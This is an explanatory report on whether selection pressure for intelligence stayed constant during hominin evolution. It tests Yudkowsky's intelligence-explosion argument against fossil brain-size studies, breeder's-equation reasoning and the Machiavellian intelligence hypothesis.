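# Was selection pressure for intelligence roughly constant during human evolution?

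## The argument from human evolution and its need for a steady pressure

Human intelligence evolved in the several million years since the human lineage split from that of chimpanzees. Over that time the brains of hominins, the members of the human lineage after the split, grew to around four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and hominins began to make stone tools, control fire and speak. Few biologists doubt that natural selection caused much of this change. They disagree about which benefits of a better brain outweighed its drawbacks, and so also about whether selection for intelligence was equally strong throughout or stronger at some times than others.

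The disagreement matters to an argument from outside biology. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the hominin record as evidence about how hard it is to improve a mind. He reasoned that if each improvement had been much harder than the one before, evolution should have slowed down as brains got better, and it did not. This argument works well enough if selection pressure for intelligence, meaning how strongly reproductive success depended on it, was about the same in every period. If the pressure kept increasing, the same record is consistent with improvements becoming more difficult.

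### The 2013 argument

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The open question for Yudkowsky is how much return a mind gets from using its intelligence to improve itself. If the returns shrink quickly, the process dies out.

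Yudkowsky compares three stages of human evolution: *Australopithecus*, an early upright-walking hominin with a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's; *Homo erectus*, a later and larger-brained hominin; and our own species. If returns had diminished steeply, with each further unit of selection yielding a much smaller cognitive gain than the one before, the step from *erectus* to *sapiens* should have taken roughly ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *erectus*, but it did not. A footnote calls this version "incredibly oversimplified". Yudkowsky adds that natural selection improves minds crudely and without foresight, and that how it works hardly changed over the period. He concludes that if "a steady pressure from natural selection" kept producing worthwhile gains, researchers who make themselves smarter "ought to go FOOM", his slang for runaway growth.

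That last step rests on simple calculus, which Yudkowsky had set out five years earlier in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). Let y be a level of ability. A constant push from outside gives y = mt, a straight line. If the ability improves itself, dy/dt = my, and the solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). But m stays constant only if improvement gets no harder as y grows. Suppose instead that the yield of each unit of effort falls as m/y. Then dy/dt = m, and ability again grows in a straight line. If the yield falls faster than that, growth slows down. The path of a self-improving mind therefore depends on how returns to effort change as ability rises, and the hominin record is the first evidence Yudkowsky offers about those returns.

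The premise appears most plainly in the 2008 post, where "constant natural selection pressure" on hominin genes produces improvement that looks linear or accelerating. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, from the same year, includes an objection. One character asks why brains have been getting steadily larger if evolution is running into diminishing returns. The other replies that it is probably just sexual selection, and the conversation moves on without answering that objection.

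Yudkowsky takes up the objection in Section 3.6 of the 2013 text. A critic there points out that three named fossils prove little, because someone still has to show that the 3.2 million years between the first and second did not contain a very different amount of cognitive improvement from the 1.8 million years between the second and third. Yudkowsky answers that the changes in throat shapes, tools, campfires and brain sizes all look to him linear or somewhat faster than linear. He also grants that selection pressures "almost certainly increased, and may have increased by quite a lot". The total amount of selection on a species is limited, but selection can shift from one trait to another, and brains decide contests between two humans far more often than contests between two scorpions.

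He still holds to the conclusion. He thinks rising pressure explains why brain growth seems to speed up, so the returns need only have been constant, and that arguing for falling returns requires "a baroque interpretation" of the record. His reasons are that other species should nearly have caught up with humans if each step were harder than the last, and that a mutation with too small an advantage almost never spreads. This report evaluates his reply after the individual explanations of brain growth, because its strength depends on how much the pressure rose and why.

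### What selection pressure measures

Plant and animal breeders use the breeder's equation, R = h²S, to predict how far a trait will move when some individuals reproduce more than others. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, calls it a cornerstone of quantitative genetics, the study of traits that vary by degree. S, the selection differential, is the trait's average among parents minus its average in the whole population. R, the response, is the change in the average from one generation to the next. Heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from the genetic differences parents reliably pass on.

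Evolutionary biologists mostly use an equivalent form that Lande and Arnold introduced, R = V_A × β. V_A is the additive genetic variance, which is the heritable part of the variation, and β is the selection gradient, which is selection pressure in the strict sense. β is the slope of the best-fitting line when each individual's number of offspring, divided by the population average, is plotted against the trait. *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance*, a paper on plant breeding, shows that the two forms agree. Heritability is V_A divided by the total variance, and β is S divided by the total variance, so both forms equal V_A × S divided by the total variance.

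In an invented hominin population, braincase volume averages 600 cm³, with a standard deviation of 50 cm³ (a variance of 2,500) and a heritability of 0.4, so the additive genetic variance V_A is 0.4 × 2,500 = 1,000. Bigger-brained individuals leave slightly more children, so the parents, counted once for each child, average 605 cm³. The selection differential S is therefore 5 cm³, and the response R is 0.4 × 5 = 2 cm³ in one generation. The selection gradient β is 5/2,500 = 0.002, meaning that one extra cm³ goes with 0.2% more offspring, and V_A × β = 1,000 × 0.002 gives the same response of 2 cm³.

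Traits seldom evolve alone, though, and genes that enlarge the brain may also enlarge the body. The multi-trait form of the equation, Δz = Gβ, accounts for this with a table G, which lists the genetic variance of each trait and the genetic covariance of each pair. Suppose that in the same population brain size has no effect on reproduction (its β is zero), each extra kilogram of body weight goes with 2% more offspring, and the genetic covariance of brain and body is 50. The braincase still grows by 50 × 0.02 = 1 cm³ per generation. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, a study of *Brassica rapa* plants, calls this the indirect component of the response. Such effects are also why β is a better measure of pressure than S. In this population, S for brain size could be positive merely because heavier individuals tend to have bigger brains. *Quantitative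 Genetic Modeling of the Parental Care Hypothesis* defines β as a measure of a trait's relationship to fitness independent of other traits.

Yudkowsky uses "pressure" more loosely. He writes that more variance in a trait that affects fitness "automatically implies increased selective pressure" on it. If all the variances in the invented population double while β stays at 0.002, S rises from 5 to 10 and R from 2 to 4. The pressure has then doubled in his sense, even though β, the strict measure, is unchanged. So some of the rise in pressure that he concedes could be a rise in variation rather than in β.

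The equation also predicts change over only a few generations, which limits its use over millions of years. *Predicting Thermal Adaptation by Looking Into Populations' Genomic Past* warns that β depends heavily on which proxy for fitness a researcher measures. Houchmandzadeh objects that the equation relies on a normal distribution of genotypes among the parents, which nobody can observe. For hominins, the equation is more useful for separating the causes of change than for calculating the change. The theory also gives no reason to expect a constant pressure. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, a review of models, writes the gradient with a subscript for time because its value may differ in every generation.

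### One curve, two unknowns

Cognition can evolve faster for three reasons. β can rise, so that cleverness matters more for reproduction. Heritable variation (V_A) can increase. Or the same selection on the same variation can produce a larger cognitive gain, for example because a better-wired brain gains more ability from each added cm³. The cognitive gain per generation is β × V_A × k, where k is the gain in cognition per unit of change in the trait.

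Yudkowsky's question about how hard it is to improve minds is mostly about k. But his argument tries to infer the returns to selection from the record. These returns are V_A × k, the cognitive gain that one unit of accumulated selection pressure produces. A surge of new variation would therefore make improving minds look easier, at least for a while.

The larger problem is that fossils and tools show, at best, how fast cognition improved. That rate is the product of pressure and returns, so it cannot determine both. Suppose each of Yudkowsky's two intervals brought the same cognitive gain. The same fossils would then fit rising, flat or falling returns, depending on the pressure. If the pressure was constant, the later gain took 1.8 million years of selection against 3.2 million for the earlier one, so returns rose by a factor of about 1.8. If the pressure was 1.8 times as strong in the later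 interval, returns were flat. If it was five times as strong, the later gain took the equivalent of 9 million years of selection at the earlier pressure, and returns fell to just over a third of their earlier level.

Breeders who face the same problem have more data. *Analysis of historical selection in winter wheat* estimates past selection by solving Δz = Gβ for β, which is possible because trait measurements and genetic markers provide both G and the response. Nobody can measure G in *Homo erectus*, so evidence about the pressure on hominin intelligence has to come from sources other than the growth curve, such as comparisons among living primates, records of past climate and diet, or, for recent times, DNA.

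Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument* traces this idea to a 2018 blog post by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano argued that chimpanzee evolution never selected primarily for making technology or accumulating culture, and that hominins advanced rapidly once selection turned to such things. *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds?* (2021) explains that, on this argument, the growth of intelligence looks continuous when measured from that change in selection. Christiano was concerned with whether AI would improve in a sudden jump, but his argument bears on Yudkowsky's premise of steady selection pressure.

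In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo (2020) named the argument and asked why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching. He gave a 40% chance that these skills are of little use to species without humanlike general and social abilities, 45% that selection does not favour them directly (a speaker gains nothing without a listener, who may not repay the favour), and 15% that they are too complex for such species to acquire. The first two explanations imply a low β and the third implies low returns, so Ngo's guesses, which he calls very rough, put 85% on weak selection pressure. He called Christiano's argument "a plausible consideration, but far from fully convincing".

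### From brain to cognition, and from cognition to offspring

Fossils preserve brain size, but a larger brain helps reproduction only if it improves cognition and better cognition leads to more surviving children. Yudkowsky separates these two links. His standard example of extreme intelligence, the mathematician John von Neumann, had one child, so the second link can be weak even where the first is strong. Selection pressure on brain size reflects the combined effect of both links minus the burden of the extra tissue, which is considerable, since the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy.

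Yudkowsky argues from this that if a mutation let a smaller brain do the same work, and further cognition brought little benefit, brains should shrink and save the energy. Hominin brains grew, so extra cognition must have remained worthwhile. In *New report*, the post that announced the 2013 text, Yudkowsky gives as an example of a new idea that the growth of the brain is evidence that the fitness gain from extra brain increased, presumably because the wiring improved.

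The argument is good, but it fits poorly with a steady selection pressure. If better wiring made extra brain tissue more valuable, then each improvement in k also raised β on brain size, so pressure and returns did not vary independently. A series of such increases might average out to a constant pressure, but nothing in the account requires it to.

### Four time courses and three questions

The same steady growth in cognition implies different things about returns depending on whether and how selection pressure for intelligence changed during human evolution.

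| Course of the pressure | What could produce it | What steady cognitive growth would then mean |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | A demand that stays the same as minds improve | Flat returns |
| Pulsed | Hard spells with quiet periods between them | Flat returns if the pulses came evenly; falling returns if they came closer together or grew stronger |
| Rising by feedback | Cleverer rivals, mates or teachers make cleverness more valuable | Falling returns |
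| Rising, then saturating | Feedback that runs into a limit, such as the energy supply | Falling returns at first, then flat ones |

Any explanation of why hominin brains grew therefore raises three questions. Which of these courses does it predict? What evidence supports that course, other than the brain growth it is meant to explain? And is the advantage positional, meaning that it depends on outdoing rivals rather than on the level of ability itself?

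Selection pressure is positional when a trait helps only those who have more of it than their rivals. A hunter who remembers the terrain finds more food whatever his neighbours can do, but a suitor who wins a mate by being slightly wittier than the next man gains only from the difference. That gain can be large even if wit is good for nothing else. Positional pressure need not fade as a population gets cleverer, because the rivals get cleverer too. It also breaks the connection between how many offspring a trait brings and how useful it is, on which Yudkowsky relies. He concedes this for runaway sexual selection, in which growth of a trait strengthens the selection for it. Small cognitive advantages could then bring "inflated fitness advantages", and to that extent, he says, we can learn less from the record about a machine working on a scientific problem, where being slightly better brings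 no disproportionate reward.

Not every explanation predicts that selection pressure rose. If the value of a better brain depended on food or climate, the pressure would have varied with the environment and could have been weakest late in human evolution. Yudkowsky concludes that selection for larger brains as such has not been strong in very recent evolutionary history, because some people today have larger heads than average without harm to their mothers at birth, and Neanderthals may have had bigger brains than ours. He leaves open whether intelligence kept improving during that time. If it did, and selection for it had also weakened, returns to selection would have been rising, and his case would be stronger than he made it.

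## What fossil skulls show about the pace of brain growth

A few hundred fossil braincases are the only record of hominin brain growth that covers the whole period Yudkowsky wrote about. Researchers can use them to check his impression that brain size rose along a straight line or a slightly steeper curve. They usually measure endocranial volume, the space inside the braincase, which the brain nearly fills.

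The volume of the braincase averaged roughly 450 cm³ about three million years ago and averages roughly 1,350 cm³ in recent people. *The pattern of evolution in Pleistocene human brain size* (Lee and Wolpoff 2003) lists 94 skulls from between 1.8 million and 50,000 years ago. Three from Dmanisi in Georgia, about 1.7 million years old, hold 600, 625 and 750 cm³. Four from about a million years ago hold between 813 and 1,004 cm³, fifteen from about 250,000 years ago hold between 917 and 1,280 cm³, and eleven from about 50,000 years ago, mostly Neanderthals, hold between 1,260 and 1,740 cm³. Some of these ranges overlap and each period has few skulls, so experts who study nearly the same fossils still disagree about whether growth was steady.

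Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of scale. An extra 50 cm³ enlarges a 450 cm³ brain by 11% but a 1,350 cm³ brain by only 4%. Most researchers therefore analyse the logarithm of volume, so that equal steps represent equal percentage increases. Lee and Wolpoff's data curve upward when plotted in cubic centimetres but look straight when plotted as logarithms. The faster-than-linear growth that Yudkowsky saw can therefore be steady percentage growth. Selection would produce such growth if a 1% larger brain increased the number of offspring by the same percentage in every period, and if heritable variation grew in proportion to average brain size.

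### One steady process or four phases

Lee and Wolpoff tested whether a single process could have produced all the growth in their sample. They sorted the 94 skulls into 17 age groups, drew one skull at random from a group and one from the group before it, and divided the difference in log volume by the time between them. They did this 500 times for each of the 16 intervals, which gave 8,000 growth rates. If brains had stayed the same size for long periods and then grown in bursts, as the theory of punctuated equilibrium proposes, the rates should form two or more peaks, with a strong one at zero. They found one peak, and the average rate was above zero. They concluded that the skulls are compatible with a single process but not with punctuated equilibrium.

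However, the test is poor at detecting changes of pace. The standard deviation of brain size within a modern population is about 10% of the average, so two random skulls differ by more than 10% on average even if nothing has evolved. The long-run trend adds only about 4% per 100,000 years. If brains alternated between not growing and growing at twice the usual pace, the two peaks would be at 0% and 8%, and differences between individuals would blur them into one. The sample also begins 1.8 million years ago, so it leaves out any earlier standstill.

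Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, merged the data of fourteen earlier studies, including Lee and Wolpoff's. This gave 233 skulls of 98 different ages, spread over 3.2 million years. He calculated the rate of change between every pair of ages, 4,747 pairs in all, and plotted the rates against the length of the interval, with both axes logarithmic. The slope of this plot shows what kind of change took place:

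- If brains grow steadily, the rate is the same over short and long intervals, and the slope is 0.
- If they wander at random, net change grows only with the square root of time, so the rate falls as the interval gets longer and the slope is −0.5.
- If they fluctuate around a fixed size, net change does not grow with time at all, and the slope is −1.

Since the date of a typical skull is uncertain by around 100,000 years, Gingerich averaged brain sizes within blocks of that length and smoothed the result slightly. He then tested every stretch of at least five blocks. Brain size was stable from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, was stable again until 700,000 years ago, and grew until 10,000 years ago. It then fell slightly, in the recent period for which DNA gives better evidence. If all the growth happened in the two growth phases, which together last about 1.2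 million years, brains grew about 2.7 times as fast in those phases as the long-run average.

That pattern would fit a pressure that came in pulses, but it depends on choices in the analysis. With 50,000-year blocks, Gingerich could no longer distinguish the two growth phases from random wandering. With 200,000-year blocks, the growth phases remained, but he could no longer distinguish the two standstills from random wandering. The boundaries between phases are also vague. Around the last one, statistically significant growth begins as early as 1.1 million years ago and significant standstill lasts as late as 400,000 years ago. He defends the 100,000-year blocks on the reasonable ground that they match the precision of the dates. Most of his analyses put turning points near 2.0, 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago, but he found no simple explanation for them in the records of climate, animal life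 or hominin behaviour.

Gingerich also treated the skulls as one broad lineage and did not correct for body size. Both choices affect the first growth phase, because early *Homo* had both a larger body and a larger brain than earlier hominins. Lee and Wolpoff write, however, that the larger body cannot account for all of the brain growth. Measured relative to body size, the change may also have started earlier. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, a study of primates that uses hominins as a test case, the australopithecines lie on a line fitted to other primates. Relative brain size rises steeply only when *Homo* appears, about 2.5 million years ago, half a million years before Gingerich's first growth phase.

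### Growth within species and replacement between them

Average brain size in a group of species can rise because brains get larger over time within each species, or because small-brained species die out while large-brained ones survive. The breeder's equation describes only change within a population, so the selection pressure inferred from skulls depends on how much of the rise took place within species.

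Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, estimated how much of the increase in brain size came from change within lineages. According to Lab Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years*, they used 94 fossils from 13 species that lived between 3.2 million and 500,000 years ago. They found that brain size increased gradually across hominins as a whole. Change within lineages accounted for 64% of the increase if they divided the fossils into many species, and 88% if they divided them into few. The rest came from the appearance of larger-brained *Homo* species and the disappearance of smaller-brained *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus*.

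Du and colleagues compared the growth within lineages with a model of change from one generation to the next, and inferred that episodes of directional selection had alternated with standstill or random drift, even though the overall trend was gradual. The episodes were too short for the fossil record to resolve, so together they look like a smooth rise. Their paper and Gingerich's therefore disagree less than their summaries suggest. Both are compatible with intermittent selection, and they differ mainly on whether the gaps were long enough to show in the fossil record.

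Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) addressed the problem of species and body size together in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. They collected 285 skulls. Many have an uncertain date or a disputed species, and 184 have no estimate of body mass. For each skull, they randomly drew an age from its possible range, a species from the candidates and, where it was missing, a body mass from the estimates for that species. They repeated this 1,000 times and paired each resulting dataset with one of 1,000 plausible family trees. They then used a regression to separate differences between species from differences within species.

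Within species, later skulls had larger braincases than earlier ones. Between species, average date was not significantly related to braincase size after accounting for body mass and kinship. Brains also grew faster within later species. The correlation between a species' growth rate and its date was 0.74, or 0.9 without the Neanderthals, whose brains grew fastest. Püschel and colleagues conclude that the skulls challenge the idea of a "single long-term, global, and constant low-level directional selective pressure". They consider the acceleration consistent with a feedback between brain size and social life, culture, technology or language, which would mean that selection pressure rose over time.

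This is the most direct fossil evidence against Yudkowsky's premise, though it shows more strongly that species differed in pace than that the pace kept rising. Püschel and colleagues tested for acceleration with a model in which a single trend steepens over time. It scored −888 on the deviance information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better, while their models that gave each species its own slope scored between −939 and −954. They report all the models because each answers a different question, but separate slopes fit better than a smooth acceleration. The missing body masses are another weakness. If a species' bodies grew over time but its skulls were assigned body masses at random, some of the brain growth that came with larger bodies would look like growth relative to body size. They partly guarded against this by accounting for geological period and region in species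 with many fossils, and by repeating the analysis with a different way of filling the gaps, which gave the same result.

### Random walks, stasis and the test for drift

Brains could also have grown without consistent selection pressure. In *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, Hubbe and Harvati (2026) tested this with 63 fossil and 24 recent *Homo* skulls. They sorted the skulls into eight groups by species and date, then arranged the groups into two lines of descent, one leading to *Homo sapiens* and the other to the Neanderthals. For the braincase, they recorded the positions of 21 points on the outside of the skull and used them to calculate a measure of overall size and the main ways in which braincases differ in shape.

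They then fitted six models to each measurement. In the directional model, each step between groups comes from a distribution whose average is above or below zero, as one would expect from a steady push. In an unbiased random walk the average step is zero, so change accumulates without a preferred direction. Under stasis the groups vary around a fixed optimum, and under strict stasis all of that variation is noise. Punctuated equilibrium has a single rapid shift, and in the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model a population moves towards an optimum and then fluctuates around it.

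Hubbe and Harvati compared the models by their Akaike weights. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) of a model is 2K − 2 ln L, where K is the number of parameters and L is the probability of the data under the model at its best-fitting values. The 2K term penalizes extra parameters, which guards against fitting noise. A model whose AIC exceeds the lowest by Δ gets a score of e^(−Δ/2). Its weight is that score divided by the sum of all the scores, which gives its share of the support among the models compared. The weights for the braincase were as follows.

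| Measurement | Directional | Random walk | Stasis | Strict stasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main axis of shape, *H. sapiens* line | 0.036 | 0.961 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Overall size, *H. sapiens* line | 0.001 | 0.163 | 0.835 | 0 |
| Main axis of shape, Neanderthal line | 0.024 | 0.931 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Overall size, Neanderthal line | 0 | 0.064 | 0.053 | 0.883 |

The other two models got no weight in any of the four cases. Hubbe and Harvati conclude that gradual directional selection played a limited role in the evolution of the *Homo* skull, and that stabilising selection, which removes individuals far from an optimum, mattered more.

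Their result is weaker evidence against selection for larger brains than it seems. The main axis of shape shows a fairly steady trend towards higher and broader braincases, and Hubbe and Harvati acknowledge that the directional model fits it better before the penalty for parameters. The directional model has three parameters and the random walk has two. Under the formula above, one extra parameter can lower a model's weight by at most a factor of 2.7, yet for the *H. sapiens* line the random walk got 27 times as much weight as the directional model. Hubbe and Harvati must have applied a steeper penalty, presumably the version of the criterion for small samples. With only five or six groups in each line, such a penalty makes it very hard for a more complex model to get more weight than a simpler one. They also say that they may lack the data to test such models properly.

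The measurements are also only indirect evidence on the question. Hubbe and Harvati had no body sizes for most of the fossils, so they used skull shape and overall size as substitutes for brain size relative to the body. Points on the outside of a skull also reflect the brow and the bony projection behind the ear, which are weak evidence about the brain. The earliest group contains only two skulls. When Hubbe and Harvati removed that group from the Neanderthal line, or pooled all Neanderthals into one group, the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck and punctuated models fitted best. The results for the *H. sapiens* line were less sensitive to such changes.

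The random-walk model takes the size of its steps from the data, so it would fit equally well if strong selection had pushed brain size up in some periods and down in others. Genetic drift, however, can produce only steps of a certain size, which makes it testable. In *Evolving a Field*, Roseman and Auerbach (2026) tested it with a formula for the variance that drift alone would produce among populations, σ² = e × t / Nₑ. Here e is the heritable variation relative to the square of the average (they use 0.009), t is the number of generations (74,000), and Nₑ is the effective population size, a measure of how many breeding individuals a population has for the purposes of drift (5,000). The observed growth lay 3.4 standard deviations from what drift would produce, or 2.1 in a second version where mutation keeps supplying new variation.

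They conclude that drift alone and strong stabilising selection around one fixed optimum are both unlikely explanations, but this depends on the population size. For a tripling of brain size over 3.2 million years, at their 29 years per generation, the first formula gives 2.5 standard deviations if the effective population was 5,000 but only 1.1 if it was 1,000. So the skulls are good but not overwhelming evidence that selection enlarged the brain.

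Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, reached a different conclusion from Hubbe and Harvati. They measured how far each hominin's brain exceeded the size expected for a primate of its body mass. The best of their four models had this excess growing in a consistent direction and at an increasing pace. Their scores convert to Akaike weights of 0.64 for that model, 0.31 for acceleration alone, 0.04 for a steady trend and 0.01 for a random walk. Akaike weights only rank the models compared, and these four did not include stasis, while Hubbe and Harvati's six did not include acceleration. The two results therefore conflict directly only over the random walk. On that point, the work of Miller and colleagues seems more relevant because it measures the brain relative to the body.

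### From growth rates to selection strengths

Brain size tripled from 450 to 1,350 cm³, a rise of 1.1 in the natural logarithm. One standard deviation is about 0.1 on that scale, so brains grew by about 11 standard deviations. This took 3.2 million years, or 128,000 generations of 25 years, so the average growth was about 0.00009 standard deviations per generation. Gingerich also estimated the typical change from one generation to the next by extrapolating from his unaveraged series, and got 0.15 standard deviations, about 1,700 times the average.

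The average growth rate implies very weak selection pressure. In the invented population of the previous section, parents had brains 5 cm³ larger than average, and brains grew by 2 cm³ per generation. At that pace, hominins would have gained the 900 cm³ in 450 generations, or about 11,000 years. With the same heritability of 0.4, the actual long-run growth requires parents' brains to have been only about 0.02 cm³ larger than average.

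Roseman and Auerbach express such pressures as a mean-standardised selection gradient, the percentage gain in offspring that goes with a 1% larger brain. They calculate it by dividing the proportional growth in brain size per generation by the heritable variation e. Studies of body mass and other physical traits in wild populations find an average gradient of around 0.3. Gingerich calculated his rates in four ways, and the same formula converts each into a gradient.

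| How the rate was obtained | Standard deviations per generation | Gain in offspring for a 1% larger brain |
|---|---|---|
| All 98 ages, extrapolated to one generation | 0.15 | 1.7% |
| Blocks of 100,000 years, extrapolated to one generation | 0.009 | 0.1% |
| The same blocks, smoothed | 0.003 | 0.035% |
| One straight line through all the skulls | 0.00011 | 0.001% |

Roseman and Auerbach also give 1.67 for the first row. For 40,000 generations they give 0.01, ten times the value in the last row. They may have left out the conversion from standard deviations to proportions of brain size, but both 0.01 and the value in the last row are too small for a field study to detect. Their value for e implies a heritability of about 0.9. If heritability were 0.4, each pressure in the table would be a little more than twice as strong.

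All four rows come from the same skulls, yet the estimated pressure differs by a factor of more than a thousand. One reason is that growth and shrinkage can cancel out. Suppose brains in the invented population grow by 2 cm³ in each of 100 generations, because each extra cm³ brings 0.2% more offspring, and then shrink by 2 cm³ in each of the next 99, because each extra cm³ now brings 0.2% fewer. After 199 generations, brains are 2 cm³ larger. Someone who sees only the first and last generations would infer a pressure about 200 times weaker than the one that acted in each generation. Roseman and Auerbach interpret the high short-term rate as including a good deal of this "jittering back and forth".

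But some of that jitter is not evolution. When two skulls of slightly different age differ in size, most of the difference may be ordinary variation between individuals or an error in dating, and extrapolating it to one generation makes it look like rapid evolution. Gingerich describes averaging over blocks as a way to filter out such noise. Roseman and Auerbach add that their estimates are probably too high because they count every change as positive, whatever its direction. The pressure in a typical generation was probably weaker than the value in the first row and stronger than the value in the last, and the skulls do not narrow this down much further. They also cannot show whether the pressure's typical strength stayed the same, since strong selection in both directions and weak selection in one direction can leave the same series of skulls.

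The conversion also assumes that heritable variation did not change. Hubbe and Harvati suggest that variation may have risen at times, when stabilising selection relaxed, and that evolution then sped up. Roseman and Auerbach examined a claim that brain size varied unusually widely in *Homo erectus*, and found nothing exceptional about either that species or *H. sapiens* among 48 primate species. But they measured total variation, only part of which is heritable, and the spread of brain size among the Dmanisi skulls is too uncertain to rule out a sizeable difference from recent humans.

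### What a pause in growth can mean

A standstill of 800,000 years, like the second one in Gingerich's series, could occur while selection still favored intelligence, because the selection pressure on brain size is a net effect. Suppose that each extra cm³ increases the number of offspring by 0.5% through better cognition and reduces it by 0.5% through the food the tissue uses and harder births. The selection gradient on brain size is then zero and brains stop growing, although selection for intelligence is as strong as ever. If better cognition brought no extra offspring and the added tissue had no drawbacks, the gradient would also be zero, and the skulls would look the same.

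Roseman and Auerbach, like Du and colleagues, think hominin brains probably stayed close to the size at which benefits and drawbacks balance, and that this optimum shifted over time, rather than selection pulling brains towards a distant fixed one. If so, the pace of growth shows how fast the optimum moved, and selection could have been strong throughout, even during the pauses. The optimum could have moved up because cognition became more valuable or because brain tissue became easier to sustain. Hubbe and Harvati favour the second kind of explanation, in which meat and cooking loosened a constraint on energy. Brains would then have grown without any increase in the benefit of being clever.

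Brains can also grow merely because selection favours larger bodies, as in the invented population. Püschel and colleagues found that species with larger bodies had larger brains, as one would expect if brain size partly followed body size. Roseman and Auerbach, citing an earlier analysis, think it more likely that selection on brains enlarged bodies. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, presents a mathematical model of development and evolution that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In that model, brains expand because they are genetically correlated with ovarian follicles that mature late in development, not because of direct selection for brain size. The correlation arises only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and what looks like cumulative culture. The model does not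 prove that brains evolved this way, but it shows that a tripling of brain size is not enough to establish strong selection on brains.

Cognition can improve while brain volume stays the same, for example if the brain's wiring gets better. So even a well-established pause in brain growth would leave open whether hominins were getting cleverer at the time. The skulls support the conclusions that brains grew at an uneven pace and that selection probably caused much of the growth. To find out whether intelligence became more beneficial or the drawbacks of brain tissue shrank, researchers have to study what hominins ate and how they lived with one another.

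## Outwitting rivals and the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis holds that hominins became clever mainly because they had to deal with one another. As a whole population gets cleverer, rivals become harder to deceive, whereas antelopes become no harder to track. If the hypothesis is right, selection pressure for intelligence grew along with intelligence.

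### Social life as a game of chess

In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) noted that apes solve hard reasoning problems in the laboratory, but that he had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full powers of reasoning on a practical problem. Natural selection tends to remove abilities that use resources but bring no benefit, so the apes' intelligence had to be useful for something. Humphrey doubted that they needed it to get food. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains of central Africa had plenty to eat, few predators and little to do. Chimpanzees do use tools, for example to fish for termites, but they learn how by trial and error or by copying older animals. A researcher who tried termite fishing could not work out in advance which probe to use or where to insert it.

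Humphrey argued that group life demands more reasoning. Each member benefits both from keeping the group together and from exploiting others within it. An animal that wants to change another's behaviour has to anticipate several possible reactions, plan a reply to each, and revise its plan when the other reacts. Humphrey compared this to chess.

The opponents also belong to the same breeding population. A heritable trait that helps an animal outwit its fellows will spread, so the next generation faces better opponents. Humphrey called this an evolutionary "ratchet". He expected it to stop either at a physiological limit or, more probably, when social life took too much time. An animal that spends the whole morning socialising has to be twice as productive in the afternoon. He therefore thought that complex societies would evolve only where better techniques made work much more productive,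 as on the savanna that human ancestors moved into.

Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten named the hypothesis in a 1988 book that reprinted Humphrey's essay. In *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, Byrne (2018) explains that the name refers to Niccolò Machiavelli's advice that a prince should be friendly and generous until that no longer benefits him. The hypothesis therefore covers alliances and reconciliation as well as deceit. Monkeys groom unrelated animals that later help them in fights, and a young monkey that sees an adult with good food sometimes screams until its higher-ranking mother drives the adult away.

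### A simulated arms race

Humphrey's argument was verbal, so it left open how strong the feedback would be and how long it would take. *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) addressed both questions with a computer simulation of 50 to 150 individuals. Genes control two traits. Learning ability, a, runs from 0 to 1 and determines how quickly an individual picks up a strategy. Cerebral capacity, c, determines how many strategies the brain can hold, up to a maximum, c_max, of 32 in the standard runs. Both traits start at zero in everyone.

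Males then use their brains to compete for mates:

- **Invention.** Each male invents a new strategy about once in 100 generations. A strategy has a usefulness in contests and a complexity, both between 0 and 1, and more useful strategies tend to be more complex.
- **Learning.** A male learns a strategy faster if his a is high, if the strategy is simple and if many others know it. Learning nearly stops once the number of strategies he knows exceeds c.
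- **Contests.** If the strategies a male knows are worth d more in total than his rival's, he wins with probability e^(d/2) / (1 + e^(d/2)).
- **Mating.** A male who wins a share p of his contests has about 10 × p^3.3 mates, so he has one if he wins half of them and ten if he wins them all.
- **Costs.** A child of either sex survives to adulthood with probability e^(−a²/8 − (c/c_max)²/8). With both traits at their maximum, 78% survive.

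Under these formulas, the rewards are very large. A male who knows one more strategy of average usefulness (0.5) than his rivals wins 56% of his contests and has about 1.5 times as many mates as they do. Capacity for one more strategy lowers a child's chance of survival by less than 1%, even close to the maximum capacity.

Gavrilets and Vose ran the simulation 40 times for each of 243 combinations of settings, and each run lasted about 30,000 generations. The populations went through three phases, and selection acted on capacity very differently in each.

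In the dormant phase, selection acts weakly against capacity. Capacity and learning ability are useless without each other, and both are useless if nobody else knows a strategy to copy. However, one trait can rise slightly above zero by chance and stay there until a mutation improves the other. With 100 individuals and 16 genes for each trait, a mutation in a given trait occurs about once in 30 generations, and most mutations disappear by chance. With realistic settings, this phase lasts 5,000 to 25,000 generations, or 125,000 to 625,000 years at 25 years per generation. Larger populations and more genes shorten it most, because both supply more mutations. The rules of competition do not change when the phase ends, so in this model a long period without cognitive growth could end without any change in the environment.

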